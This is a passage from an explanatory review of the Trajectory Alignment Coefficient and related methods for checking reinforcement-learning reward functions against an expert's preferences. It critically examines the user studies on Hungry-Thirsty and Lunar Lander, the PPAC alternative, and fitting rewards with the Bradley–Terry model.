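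Five pairs agree, one disagrees and none are tied, so the TAC is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

The practitioner can fix the fault by lowering the crash return to −91. The risky car's expected return is then 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 91 = −0.1, just below the parked car's, and the score rises to 1. But a car that crashes on 9% of its drives has an expected return of 0.91 × 10 − 0.09 × 91 = 0.91, so it still ranks above the parked car. The expert would surely object to that too, but the six pairs didn't include that comparison.

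The original reward orders the safe drive, the parked car and the crash correctly, so it would also have had a perfect score if the expert had compared only those three. Experts usually judge recordings of single runs, and these comparisons can fail to reveal that a reward weighs risk unacceptably. A practitioner who cares about risk has to ask the expert about it directly and include failure rates in the question.

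### Why shaping leaves the score unchanged

Potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy is best, so it shouldn't change a good alignment score either. Muslimani and colleagues prove that such shaping leaves the TAC unchanged in tasks that never end, if both sides of each comparison start the same way.

The proof takes only a few lines. If Φ is the potential and a trajectory visits the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, its shaped return G′ is

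$$G'(\tau) = G(\tau) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = G(\tau) + \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of every state in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the two ends remain. If the discount factor is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the term for the final state shrinks to nothing as the trajectory gets longer. Averaging over a distribution η of trajectories whose starting states follow the distribution μ gives

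$$\mathbb{E}_{\eta}[G'] = \mathbb{E}_{\eta}[G] - \mathbb{E}_{s_0\sim\mu}[\Phi(s_0)]$$

When both sides of a comparison share the same μ, shaping subtracts the same number from each. This preserves their order, so P, Q, X₀ and Y₀ don't change, and neither does the score.

The maze with a reward of −1 per step shows why the shared start is necessary. One agent starts two cells from the goal and wanders, taking four steps. Another starts six cells away and goes straight to it.

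| Run | Return | Φ at the start | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanders from two cells away | −4 | −2 | −4 + 2 = −2 |
| Goes straight from six cells away | −6 | −6 | −6 + 6 = 0 |

The potential is minus the distance to the goal, without discounting. Shaping reverses the order of the two runs because the original return counts all steps, while the shaped return counts only wasted ones. An agent would learn the same best policy from either reward, but only one of the rewards would match the expert on this pair. Muslimani and colleagues show that whenever two starting distributions differ, some potential reverses the order in this way.

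The formula for a finite trajectory in *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) retains the final term γ^T Φ(s_T). *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that in tasks that end, the potential must be zero in every terminal state. The maze satisfies this because the distance at the goal is zero. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that tasks with a time limit need a similar condition at the limit.

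Video clips often break this condition because they stop in the middle of the action. If one clip ends in a state whose potential is 10 higher than the other's, and the discount factor is 0.99, shaping shifts the comparison by 1.3 if both clips last 200 steps and by 8.2 if they last 20. For short clips, the score can therefore depend heavily on shaping that has nothing to do with the task. Leaving the shaping terms out of the score avoids this problem, and is simple if the practitioner has followed Knox's advice to keep them separate.

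In an endless task, the TAC also stays the same under positive linear rescaling, which multiplies every reward by a positive number α and adds a constant β. Each return G becomes αG + β/(1 − γ), so the returns keep their order. If runs can end at different times, the added constant can change the order of their returns and therefore the TAC, as it changed the best policy in the maze.

### Which trajectories should the expert see?

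Muslimani and colleagues recommend showing the expert runs that differ clearly in behaviour, because runs from only a small part of the task can't reveal the reward function's faults elsewhere. They suggest recording agents that have only partly learned the task, ideally from several different reward functions. Runs can also come from human demonstrations or from agents trained to copy them.

For Hungry-Thirsty, they trained agents on the task metric, stopped training early and sorted the runs by the number of steps without hunger. They drew four runs with fewer than 30 such steps, four with 30 to 59 and four with 60 or more. An optimal agent averages about 96. They used the metric in place of an expert, so the ranking contained no human error.

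They then tested whether 12 runs were enough. They took 54 reward functions, some written by participants in Booth and colleagues' study and others adapted or added, and scored each one on a small sample of runs and on a set of 1,200. Kendall's tau measured how closely the two sets of scores agreed on the order of the reward functions. They repeated this 50 times for each sample size. The last column below converts the average tau into the share of pairs of reward functions that were in the same order in both samples, ignoring ties.

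| Runs in the sample | Pairs in a full ranking | Average correlation | Standard deviation | Reward pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 0.795 | 0.131 | 90% |
| 12 | 66 | 0.828 | 0.105 | 91% |
| 25 | 300 | 0.930 | 0.036 | 96% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.979 | 0.009 | 99% |
| 500 | 124,750 | 0.992 | 0.005 | Nearly 100% |

Twelve runs are enough to tell a poor reward from a decent one. But a practitioner who compares two rewards on 12 runs will choose differently than they would with the full set about one time in eleven, and more often if the two rewards are close. Using 25 runs instead of 12 removes more than half of these errors, so it is probably worth the expert's time.

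These correlations measure only the effect of which runs happened to be sampled. The 1,200 runs came from the same sampling method as the 12, so any behaviour that the method never produces is missing from both. That could matter a great deal here, because the researchers recorded every run with food and water in the same two corners, three steps apart, to keep the starting state fixed as the shaping proof requires.

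That layout is the easy one, and some mistakes never appear in it. For example, P25's reward favours staying at the water only when the food is far away, so a sample from the easy layout cannot contain this mistake, however many runs it has.

Only the two runs within a pair have to share a start, so some pairs can start with food nearby and others with food far away, and the score can combine the expert's judgements of both. Recording agents trained on several candidate rewards also helps. An agent that has barely begun training on the task metric fails because it lacks skill, whereas one trained on P25's reward would skilfully do the wrong thing.

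The number of comparisons needed also depends on what the score is for. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* tested whether the TAC could predict which of two trained racing agents a judge would prefer. The judge was a vision-language model, which can interpret video and text. The TAC needed about 100 preferences to do clearly better than guessing. That isn't far from the 66 pairs in a ranking of 12 runs, but predicting what agents will do after training is harder than reproducing the scores from a larger sample.

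When the correct reward is known, it can stand in for the expert, and a computer can use it to instantly rank a much larger sample of runs than any expert could. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* uses the TAC to compare learned rewards with a known one on 500 runs, too many for an expert to rank. The runs share a starting state and come from different stages of training under the correct reward.

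### Faults that the score can hide

The TAC gives every pair of trips the same weight. In this example, an expert ranks four trips in the order shown below, and two reward functions each rank one pair in the wrong order.

| Trip, from best to worst | Return under reward A | Return under reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives in 20 minutes | 9 | 10 |
| Arrives in 21 minutes | 10 | 9 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 0 |
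| Crashes | −50 | 1 |

Rewards A and B both have an alignment score of 0.67, but B's mistake is more serious. Reward A's mistake delays the passenger by a minute, while reward B ranks a crash above staying parked. An agent that cannot yet complete the trip would learn from reward B to set off and crash. The practitioner needs to see which pairs the reward ranks differently from the expert, and the expert should say which of those mistakes matter.

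Easy pairs can also inflate the score. Suppose the expert adds 94 pairs that any sensible reward would order correctly, such as a normal drive against one that ends in a ditch. Reward B now gets 99 pairs out of 100 right and scores 0.98, although it still ranks the crash above staying parked. A reward with a TAC of 0.9 on one set of comparisons may therefore be worse than a reward with 0.7 on another. Practitioners can safely compare scores only when they come from the same pairs.

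The expert's mistakes limit how high a good reward can score. If 10% of the expert's answers are wrong, a reward that perfectly matches what the expert wants will agree with about 90% of the answers and score about 0.8. A reward that scores 0.9 on the same answers has probably matched some of the mistakes. Muslimani and colleagues acknowledge that preferences could mislead the design process if they don't reflect the person's true beliefs. Asking the expert to judge some pairs twice would give a rough idea of how high a score to aim for.

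A high TAC doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn the task either. Muslimani and colleagues (2026) scored rewards for Lunar Lander, the simulated spacecraft landing, against one expert's comparisons and also trained agents on those rewards. The standard reward scored 0.62, and the agents trained on it landed on the pad in every test run. One practitioner's reward scored 0.68, but its agents never landed there. Without ties, a gap of 0.06 means agreeing with the expert on three more pairs in a hundred, so the two rewards were about equally aligned by this measure.

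Such a result has at least two possible explanations. The algorithm may be unable to learn from the better-aligned reward, a problem the score isn't designed to detect. Or the reward may order many pairs of poor landings correctly but be wrong about the few comparisons that determine the best policy. The score alone can't show which happened.

### Ranking policies instead of trajectories

*Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (Wang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) criticises the TAC as too coarse, because pairwise preferences can fail to separate an excellent reward from a moderately good one. If every pair compares a skilled run with a much worse one, any moderately good reward will rank all the pairs correctly.

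Their alternative, the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC), starts from pairs of trajectories in which the expert has chosen one and rejected the other. A program then generates and ranks a series of policies that range between good and bad behaviour.

1. A learning algorithm studies the chosen trajectories and estimates Q(s, a), the return that would follow from taking action a in state s and then behaving like the expert.
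2. A second program learns to copy the rejected trajectories. The result is the lowest-ranked policy.
3. The program improves this policy in small steps until it behaves like the expert, and keeps K policies spread evenly along the way.
4. It runs each policy several times from the starting states in the data and averages the returns under the reward being tested.
5. It compares the order of those averages with the order in which it produced the policies, using Spearman's rank correlation. PPAC is the average of this correlation over all the starting states.

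The improvement in step 3 makes an action more likely if its estimated value is above the current policy's average:

$$\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_k(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)-\bar Q_k(s)}{\alpha}\right)$$

Here Q̄ₖ(s) is the average of Q over the actions that policy πₖ would take in state s, α controls the size of the step, and Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a policy chooses equally between two actions with values of 6 and 4, and α is 1. The average is 5, so the program multiplies the better action's probability by e and divides the other's by e. After rescaling, the better action has a probability of 88%, which rises to 98% after another round. Wang and colleagues prove that every step produces a better policy as long as the estimates of Q are exact.

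Spearman's correlation also runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on order. If a reward's ranking of five policies differs from the expert's only by a swap of two neighbours, the correlation is 0.9. Like the TAC, PPAC stays the same under potential-based shaping and positive linear rescaling.

The researchers tested both scores on two tasks. In DoorKey, an agent in a small grid has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot has to run forwards without wasting effort. For each task, they made four variants of the correct reward. One added potential-based shaping, one added a small bonus for an unrelated goal, one added a large bonus for that goal, and one carried no information about the task. A good score should be about equal for the correct and shaped rewards and fall as the bonus grows.

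| Reward | TAC, DoorKey | PPAC, DoorKey | TAC, HalfCheetah | PPAC, HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Correct with shaping | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Small unrelated bonus | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Large unrelated bonus | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Uninformative | −1.00 | −0.94 | −1.00 | −0.93 |

PPAC ranks the rewards in the expected order on both tasks, while the TAC gives every reward except the uninformative one a perfect score. PPAC also does better than STARC, even though STARC uses the correct reward. In HalfCheetah, STARC scores the harmless shaped reward below the one with a small unrelated bonus.

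However, the comparison puts the TAC at a disadvantage. It had only five chosen and five rejected runs per maze in DoorKey, and 50 of each in HalfCheetah. All the chosen runs came from a fully trained agent and all the rejected runs from a half-trained one, so the data contained no comparisons between runs of similar quality. Muslimani and colleagues had recommended a varied sample, and their own had three levels of performance. The TAC can also score a ranked list of policies, because such a list is a collection of pairs. PPAC's advantage therefore probably comes from the intermediate policies rather than from a better way of comparing rankings.

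Two of the researchers' own variants, which changed only how they produced the intermediate policies, support this explanation. One added increasing amounts of noise to a copy of the expert. In DoorKey, it scored the reward with the small unrelated bonus above the correct one. The other took policies from different stages of a program learning to imitate the expert. In HalfCheetah, it gave the reward with the large bonus 0.95 and the correct reward 0.98, which is almost as uninformative as the TAC's row of ones.

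However, PPAC requires a simulator that can start from chosen states, whereas the TAC can be computed from old recordings. With 20 policies and 50 starting states, as in HalfCheetah, there are 1,000 combinations to run, each several times if outcomes are random. The same runs can be reused for every candidate reward, so the extra computation matters less when there are many rewards to compare.

PPAC's assumptions about the expert are a more serious drawback. It treats every chosen trajectory as the work of a single expert who behaves optimally. That suits demonstrations of skilled behaviour, but not the Lunar Lander comparisons, in which the expert sometimes preferred a quick crash to a slow one. PPAC would treat the quick crash as expert flying, whereas the TAC would record only what the expert meant, that the quick crash was better than the slow one.

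Wang and colleagues name two further limits. With few comparisons, the estimates of Q may be poor, so the policies may not improve at every step. The score would then measure agreement with a wrong ranking, and no expert has checked the intermediate policies. Also, a high PPAC, like a high TAC, supports a reward only in the situations that the trajectories cover.

A practitioner could get much of the benefit without these assumptions by recording runs from several partly trained agents, asking the expert to rank the runs, and computing the TAC on that ranking. The experiments don't compare this method with the automatic ranking, so they don't show how much the automatic ranking adds.

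## Does seeing an alignment score lead practitioners to better rewards?

Two user studies, each with 11 practitioners, have tested this. In both, those who saw the TAC did better and found the work easier. The evidence is fairly good that the score makes the work feel easier, and decent that it helps people pick the better of two finished rewards, at least when one is badly broken. It is much less certain that the score helps people build a better reward from scratch, which is what practitioners usually have to do.

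### Choosing between two finished rewards

Muslimani and colleagues (2025) asked 11 practitioners to choose between ready-made reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty on the 4 × 4 grid. All 11 had done research on reinforcement learning, and three had also used it at work. They read about the task, took a quiz on its rules and, apart from two early participants, played it themselves. The researchers then told them that a domain expert had ranked 12 recorded runs, which the participants could watch as video clips. For each pair of reward functions, they had to pick the one that better reflected the expert's preferences.

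Each person made four choices in each of three conditions. In the reward-only condition, they saw only the numbers in each reward function. In the TAC condition, they also saw each function's score. In the plot condition, they saw the scores and a chart showing the expert's ranking of the runs beside the ranking under each reward function.

The researchers trained agents on both rewards in a pair to find out which was better. They used three learning algorithms with 18 settings each and ten runs per setting, or 540 agents per reward. They counted a reward as better if its agents spent more steps without hunger, both at the end of training and over the whole of training.

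| | Reward only | TAC | TAC and plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better reward chosen | 65% | 93% (p = 0.01) | 95% (p = 0.006) |
| Workload, from 1 to 7 | 3.19 | 1.96 (p = 0.003) | 1.83 (p = 0.02) |
| Time taken | 11.0 minutes | 5.6 minutes (p = 0.04) | 6.6 minutes (p = 0.07) |

Each p-value compares a condition with the reward-only condition. After the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, the differences in time were not statistically significant. The test statistics fit one-sided tests, which only count differences in the expected direction. Doubling the p-values for the choices gives about 0.02 and 0.01, so that result doesn't depend on whether the tests are one-sided or two-sided.

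Guessing would be right half the time, so 65% is a poor result for people with research experience. Three participants chose perfectly with no help, so the other eight were right only about 52% of the time. Those three took longer when they had the plot, probably because it gave them more to read. Six of the other eight spent more time in the reward-only condition than with help and still chose worse.

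The plot made almost no difference to accuracy, since 93% and 95% are probably 41 and 42 correct choices out of 44. But eight of the 11 participants liked the condition with the plot best. One valued seeing "exactly which trajectories were aligned vs not", and two complained that the score on its own was too condensed. Another wrote that, without the score, it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess".

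The paper's abstract reports that the score increased the success rate "by 41%", which is easy to misread because it is a relative increase. The figure fits 29 correct choices without the score and 41 with it (41/29 ≈ 1.41). In absolute terms, the success rate rose by about 27 percentage points.

The abstract also reports that the score reduced workload "by 1.5x", although the means in the table give ratios of 1.63 and 1.74. Neither ratio means much, because both depend on the scale starting at 1. If the same answers ran from 0 to 6, the first pair of means would be 2.19 and 0.96, and their ratio would be 2.3 instead of 1.63. It is clearer to say that workload fell by 1.2 to 1.4 points on a scale from 1 to 7.

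### How hard were the choices?

In 11 of the 12 reward pairs listed in the paper's supplement, agents trained on the better reward averaged between 30 and 52 fed steps per 200-step episode, while agents trained on the worse one averaged fewer than two. In the remaining pair, the averages were 39 and 31, with a standard deviation of about 40 for each, so choosing the worse reward there hardly matters.

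All 11 of the failing rewards share P25's mistake of giving a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty. None of the better rewards does this. In one pair, the two functions differ only in that number:

| Reward function | Hungry and thirsty | Hungry, not thirsty | Fed and thirsty | Fed, not thirsty | Fed steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | −5 | 0 | 3.25 | 5 | 31.6 |
| Worse | −5 | 1.5 | 3.25 | 5 | 1.2 |

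Someone who rejected every reward function that rewarded the agent for being hungry would have got at least 11 of the 12 pairs right without a score. The three participants who chose perfectly may have noticed this. A few minutes spent teaching the others how rewards add up might have helped them as much as the score did, but the study didn't test this. But the rule only works for this task, whereas a score can expose a fault that the practitioner doesn't understand.

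The score also nearly revealed the answer, because the researchers used the task metric both to rank the 12 runs, in place of an expert, and to determine which reward was better. A reward that agrees with the ranking of 12 recorded runs won't necessarily train a good agent, so the test wasn't entirely circular. But participants could do well by picking the reward with the higher score, without understanding either reward. A real expert would rank runs less consistently than the task metric and might care about things it leaves out.

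The study also can't separate the benefit of the score from the benefit of having a computer add up the rewards. Participants in the reward-only condition didn't see the return of each run, so they had to do the sums themselves, which one of them called very hard and time-consuming on paper. A plain list of returns might have been enough to help them.

These objections limit the result but don't refute it. The researchers took most of the failing rewards from Booth and colleagues' participants or rescaled rewards those participants had written, so practitioners do write rewards like these. Most people in this study couldn't spot the fault by reading the rewards, but nearly all could once they had the score.

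### Setting eight weights for a lunar lander

Muslimani and colleagues (2026) then tested the score on a harder job, in which practitioners set the weights themselves. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft starts near the top of the screen and has to land between two flags. The agent controls a main engine and side engines. The reward is a weighted sum of eight features:

- the change since the last step in distance to the pad, speed, tilt and the number of legs touching the ground
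- whether the main engine is firing, and whether a side engine is
- whether the lander has crashed, and whether it has landed safely

The researchers supplied these features and assumed they were sufficient, so the 11 participants only had to choose the weights. One of the researchers acted as the expert, using the 148 comparisons of video clips described earlier. Participants could watch 15 of the compared pairs to learn what the expert wanted.

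The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. Everyone could change the weights as often as they liked and see each clip's return under the current weights. The six people in the TAC group also saw the score. The five in the control group did not, but they could count for themselves how many of the 15 pairs their reward ranked correctly, so the comparison is fairer than the one in Hungry-Thirsty.

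The researchers then trained agents on each person's final reward. They did five training runs per reward, took five policies from near the end of each run and tested each policy five times. A landing counted as a success if at least one leg came down between the flags.

| | With the TAC (6 people) | Without (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Successful landings | 63% (standard error 18 points) | 20% (standard error 20 points) |
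| Workload, from 1 to 7 | 2.81 (standard error 0.24) | 4.07 (standard error 0.41) |
| Average number of adjustments | 44 | 49.6 |

The difference in landings has a one-sided p-value of 0.042. A two-sided test, which also allows for the score making people do worse, gives about 0.083, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The difference in workload is below that threshold on both tests, with a one-sided p-value of 0.018 and a two-sided one of about 0.036.

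The control group's 20% comes entirely from one person, whose agents landed successfully 99% of the time. The other four people's agents never landed successfully. In the TAC group, three people's agents landed at least 99% of the time, and the others managed 60%, 17% and 0%. If success means designing a reward that trains agents to land almost every time, three of six people succeeded with the score and one of five without it. If the score had no effect, a difference at least that large in the same direction would still occur about 35% of the time.

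Random assignment also doesn't reliably balance skill between groups this small. The TAC group rated its own experience in reward design at 5.8 out of 7 on average and the control group at 5.0. That difference was not statistically significant either, but one or two more skilled people in the TAC group could account for much of the result.

Participants in both groups chose weights without training an agent. Most practitioners train an agent and watch what it does, and the study doesn't compare the score with that method. A person who had seen the lander drift away from the pad would probably have changed the weights even without a score.

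### Did higher scores go with more landings?

The paper's appendix gives the score and the landing rate for every participant's final reward, including those of people who never saw their score.

| TAC | Saw the score? | Successful landings | Adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | Yes | 99% | 89 |
| 0.76 | Yes | 100% | 80 |
| 0.75 | Yes | 60% | 19 |
| 0.73 | Yes | 17% | 55 |
| 0.68 | No | 0% | 8 |
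| 0.64 | No | 99% | 86 |
| 0.62 | Yes | 100% | 5 |
| 0.61 | No | 0% | 21 |
| 0.42 | Yes | 0% | 16 |
| 0.41 | No | 0% | 54 |
| 0.24 | No | 0% | 79 |

Alignment scores and landing success rates are correlated, with a Spearman rank correlation of about 0.65. In this small sample, low scores predicted failure much more reliably than high scores predicted success. None of the four lowest-scoring rewards produced a successful landing, while success rates for the other seven ranged from 0% to 100%.

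The three lowest-scoring rewards contain mistakes that are easy to see once someone points them out. Two of them reward the lander for moving away from the pad, because they give the distance feature a positive weight instead of a negative one. The third gives the lander 20 for crashing. One of the three people who wrote these rewards could see a score of 0.42 and still submitted the reward after 16 adjustments. A low score doesn't show which weight is wrong, and Muslimani and colleagues suggest extending the method to measure alignment for each feature.

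Two participants further up the table wrote very similar rewards with opposite results.

| Feature | Weights of the reward scoring 0.68 | Weights of the reward scoring 0.62 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in distance | −1 | −1 |
| Change in speed | 0 | 0.1 |
| Change in tilt | −1 | −0.1 |
| Change in leg contact | 1 | 1 |
| Side engine firing | −0.1 | 0 |
| Main engine firing | −0.1 | 0 |
| Crash | −10 | −10 |
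| Safe landing | 10 | 10 |
| **Successful landings** | **0%** | **100%** |

The engine penalties probably explain the difference. Each penalty is only 0.1, compared with a landing reward of 10, but it applies at every step. Ignoring discounting, firing both engines for 50 steps cancels the reward for a safe landing, which discourages the agent from using the engines it needs to land. The same penalties may even have raised the alignment score, because the expert sometimes preferred runs that saved fuel. The weights on speed and tilt also differ, and only retraining with one change at a time could show which differences matter.

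Booth and colleagues found practitioners overlooking how small rewards add up in Hungry-Thirsty. The TAC uses whole returns, so it can catch this error, but only if the clips include the relevant behaviour. If no pair compares a lander that burns a lot of fuel and lands with one that saves fuel but doesn't land, the score can't show that the fuel penalty is too high.

The reward that scored 0.73 has a different weakness. It gives 1,000 for a safe landing and nothing for anything else, so it ties every pair of failed runs. A reward that ranked 53% of pairs correctly and tied the rest would score 0.73, because the score is the square root of the share ranked correctly when no pairs are ranked wrongly. The landing reward expresses the main goal well but is too sparse for agents to learn from easily, and the alignment score doesn't measure how easily agents can learn from a reward.

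Other rewards, which a program fitted to the same expert's comparisons, also show that a higher score doesn't guarantee more landings. They scored at least 0.80, but agents trained on them landed less often than agents trained on the standard reward, which scored 0.62.

### Tuning to the score

Four of the six people in the TAC group, who could see their alignment score, scored higher than anyone in the control group. The TAC group averaged 0.68 and the control group 0.52. People can evidently raise the score when they can see it, but that helps only if the score still measures what the expert wants after people have tuned their weights to it.

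The danger is greatest when there are few comparisons and many weights. Suppose the expert has compared 15 pairs and the reward has eight weights. There are 2¹⁵ possible sets of answers, and a standard result about linear rules, Cover's theorem, gives the share of them that some choice of weights can match perfectly:

$$\frac{2\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{14}{k}}{2^{15}} = \frac{19{,}816}{32{,}768} \approx 0.60$$

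So even if the expert had answered by tossing a coin, there would be a 60% chance that some set of weights scored a perfect 1. A person adjusting weights by hand wouldn't necessarily find that set, but might get close after 89 adjustments.

This extreme case probably did not apply to the Lunar Lander participants. Their reported scores differ by as little as 0.01, whereas changing one pair out of 15 would move the score by 0.13. The scores must therefore come from a larger set, most likely all 148 pairs, and eight weights could very rarely match that many random answers.

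A practitioner can guard against tuning the weights to chance patterns in the expert's comparisons by holding some comparisons back until the weights are final. If the alignment score is much lower on those, the reward has fitted the others too closely. Neither user study held comparisons back, though the selection study had less need to because its participants couldn't change the rewards.

### Does easier work mean better work?

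Both studies measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a survey in which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they performed. Researchers often average the six ratings, as *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) does with a 21-point version of the survey. The Hungry-Thirsty study added three questions about confidence and how helpful the feedback was.

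Workload fell by more than a point in both studies, whether the same people tried every condition or different people tried each one. But part of the drop may come from the survey, which counts feeling successful as lower workload. People who see a score of 0.8 have a reason to feel successful even if their reward is no better. In the Lunar Lander study, the TAC group rated itself as more successful. That seems justified for four of the six people, given their landing rates, but the other two had rates of 17% and 0%.

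The votes at the end of the Hungry-Thirsty study also favored the alignment score. All 11 participants said that one of the two conditions with the score made choosing easiest, and nine (82%) said that one of them gave the most useful information. Since two of the three conditions included the score, random voting would give them about 67% of the votes on average, and at least nine of the 11 votes roughly one time in four. The 82% in the abstract is therefore weak evidence. The unanimous vote on ease is much stronger evidence, because random voting would produce it only about 1% of the time.

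Eleven people is also a small sample for this kind of survey. *Synthetic TLX* (2026) calculated that its planned workload study, in which each person tried several conditions, would need 54 people per task for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. With 11 people, the chance would be only about one in three. Small studies can still detect large effects, and the drop in workload in Hungry-Thirsty was large. But when a small study finds a significant difference, it tends to overestimate the difference.

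### The missing expert

Neither study let participants talk to an outside expert. In Hungry-Thirsty the expert was a formula, and in Lunar Lander it was a researcher whose answers had been recorded in advance. Using a researcher as the expert is common in this field. According to *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), a review of work from 2012 to 2024 found that fewer than half of the proposed preference-learning algorithms had been tested with people other than their authors.

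A live expert could make the score less useful or more useful. Practitioners could ask the expert why a quick crash is better than a slow one, and might then need no score. But the expert could also look at the pairs that the reward gets wrong and compare new ones, which would help with gaps that a fixed set of clips can't reveal.

The time figures also leave out the expert's work, as Muslimani and colleagues acknowledge. In Hungry-Thirsty, seeing the score saved about 80 seconds per choice. Ranking 12 runs takes roughly 30 comparisons, or ten minutes if the expert needs 20 seconds for each, so it would take about eight choices to save as much time as the expert spent. In Lunar Lander, the 148 comparisons would take about 50 minutes at the same speed, and the score saved practitioners fewer than six adjustments on average. Only a better reward could justify collecting that many comparisons,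 since they save the practitioner little time.

Judging clips doesn't seem to be unpleasant work. In the user study for *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, eight people each gave 100 ratings to clips of one or both of two simulated robots. They reported an average workload of 2.05 out of 7, lower than either group in the Lunar Lander study. But rating one clip at a time is easier than comparing two, and a physician or racing driver has less time to spare than a volunteer.

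### Tests of other tools

Muslimani was the first author of both studies, and no independent group seems to have published a replication of either. The closest evidence comes from tests of other tools for turning a person's wishes into a reward, but none of these tests compares a tool with the TAC.

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, tested a way of building rewards from scratch that has no alignment score. Designers usually look for one set of weights that works in every environment, and fixing the behaviour in one environment often breaks it in another. Ratner and colleagues let people choose separate weights for each environment instead. A program then treats each set of weights as a clue about the true reward. It assumes that a person is more likely to choose weights that lead to good behaviour in that environment, and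 combines the clues into a probability for every possible reward:

$$P(\theta \mid \tilde\theta_1,\dots,\tilde\theta_N) \propto P(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde\theta_i \mid \theta)$$

Here θ is a candidate for the true weights and θ̃ᵢ is the set the person chose for environment i. The robot plans with the average of the resulting distribution.

The researchers recruited 30 people online for a grid world and 60 for a simulated robot arm. Everyone used sliders to set reward weights, both separately for each environment and jointly for all of them. Setting them separately took 51% less time on average, and participants found it easier. The resulting rewards also had 70% less regret in environments that participants hadn't seen while choosing weights. The samples were larger than those in the TAC studies.

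However, participants could see the path they were supposed to produce, so they didn't have to work out what an expert wanted. The method helped most when each environment contained some but not all of the relevant features, and it saved a significant amount of time with five environments but not with three, seven or nine. Considering layouts one at a time might still be worth trying for a task like Hungry-Thirsty, where many rewards work in one layout and fail in another.

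Another approach is to help people compare many behaviours at once. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a display that sorts clips into groups of similar behaviour. The user compares whole groups, and a program learns a reward from the answers. Ten people with at least a year of experience in reinforcement learning trained a simulated hopping robot using both this display and ordinary pairwise comparison, giving 21 minutes of feedback with each method.

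| | Groups | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average true reward of the final policy | 1,043 | 648 |
| Preferences that contradicted the true reward | 10.8% | 12.8% |

With groups, people gave 87% more preferences in the same time. Groups led to the better policy in seven of the ten sessions, but the researchers say they can't claim that the difference in final reward is statistically significant. If both methods were equally good, groups would win at least seven sessions about 17% of the time. Several participants found the display harder to use, and the person with the best result called it more cognitively demanding. Ease and quality don't always improve together, so a drop in workload is poor evidence that a tool leads to better rewards.

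*Interactive Reward Tuning* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) presents a similar display for choosing reward weights. In tests, it took 15 queries to reach 95% to 97% of the best possible result, a few percent better than pairwise comparison. But the users were simulated with a known formula, so the tests did not account for people misunderstanding the chart.

Larger studies with people are possible. In *Enabling End Users to Program Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, Ayalew and colleagues (2025) had 409 people program a simulated household robot online. Experienced practitioners are much harder to recruit, but a study of the TAC wouldn't need that many. Fifty practitioners, an outside expert and a control group that can train agents and watch them would give a far better idea of whether the score improves the rewards people actually write.

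## Can a reward be fitted to an expert's preferences instead of tuned by hand?

Yes. Practitioners in the Lunar Lander study adjusted eight weights more than 40 times on average, and a program can search for the weights instead, using the same comparisons. The fitted rewards did about as well as the ones people had tuned while seeing the alignment score. But in all three open-source tasks where the researchers tried fitting, agents trained on the standard reward did better than agents trained on the fitted one. Other methods use feedback to correct a reward the practitioner has already written.

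### From choices to weights

The standard method uses the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula that Knox and colleagues used to predict choices between clips. Here it applies to the returns G of two trajectories, and a larger gap makes the choice more certain:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(G(\tau_1)-G(\tau_2))}}$$

The program looks for the reward that makes the expert's actual choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the cross-entropy loss over all N pairs:

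$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \ln P(\text{chosen}_k \succ \text{rejected}_k)$$

Suppose a lander's reward has two weights, 1 for landing on the pad and −0.1 for each step with an engine firing. The expert prefers run A, which lands on the pad after firing an engine for 40 steps, to run B, which misses the pad after firing one for 10.

| | Landing weight | Engine weight | Return of A | Return of B | Probability of choosing A | Loss |
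|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | −0.1 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 12% | 2.13 |
| After one update | 1.0009 | −0.074 | −1.94 | −0.74 | 23% | 1.47 |

Each weight changes by the step size (here 0.001) times (1 − P) times the difference between the runs on that feature, where P is the 12% in the first row. The runs differ by 30 engine steps but only one landing, so the update shrinks the penalty for fuel and barely changes the reward for landing. The expert may instead have meant that landing is worth more. One pair of runs can't show which the expert meant, so the program needs other pairs, such as two landings that used different amounts of fuel.

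Unlike the answers to Shi and Knox's questions, ordinary comparisons often conflict, and a fitted reward then has to get some of them wrong.

### A smooth version of the alignment score

A program can't easily maximise the TAC itself. The score counts agreements, and a tiny change in a weight usually leaves the count as it was, so the program gets no hint about which way to move. Muslimani and colleagues (2026) therefore replace the count with tanh, a smooth function that rises from −1 to 1. Their Soft-TAC is

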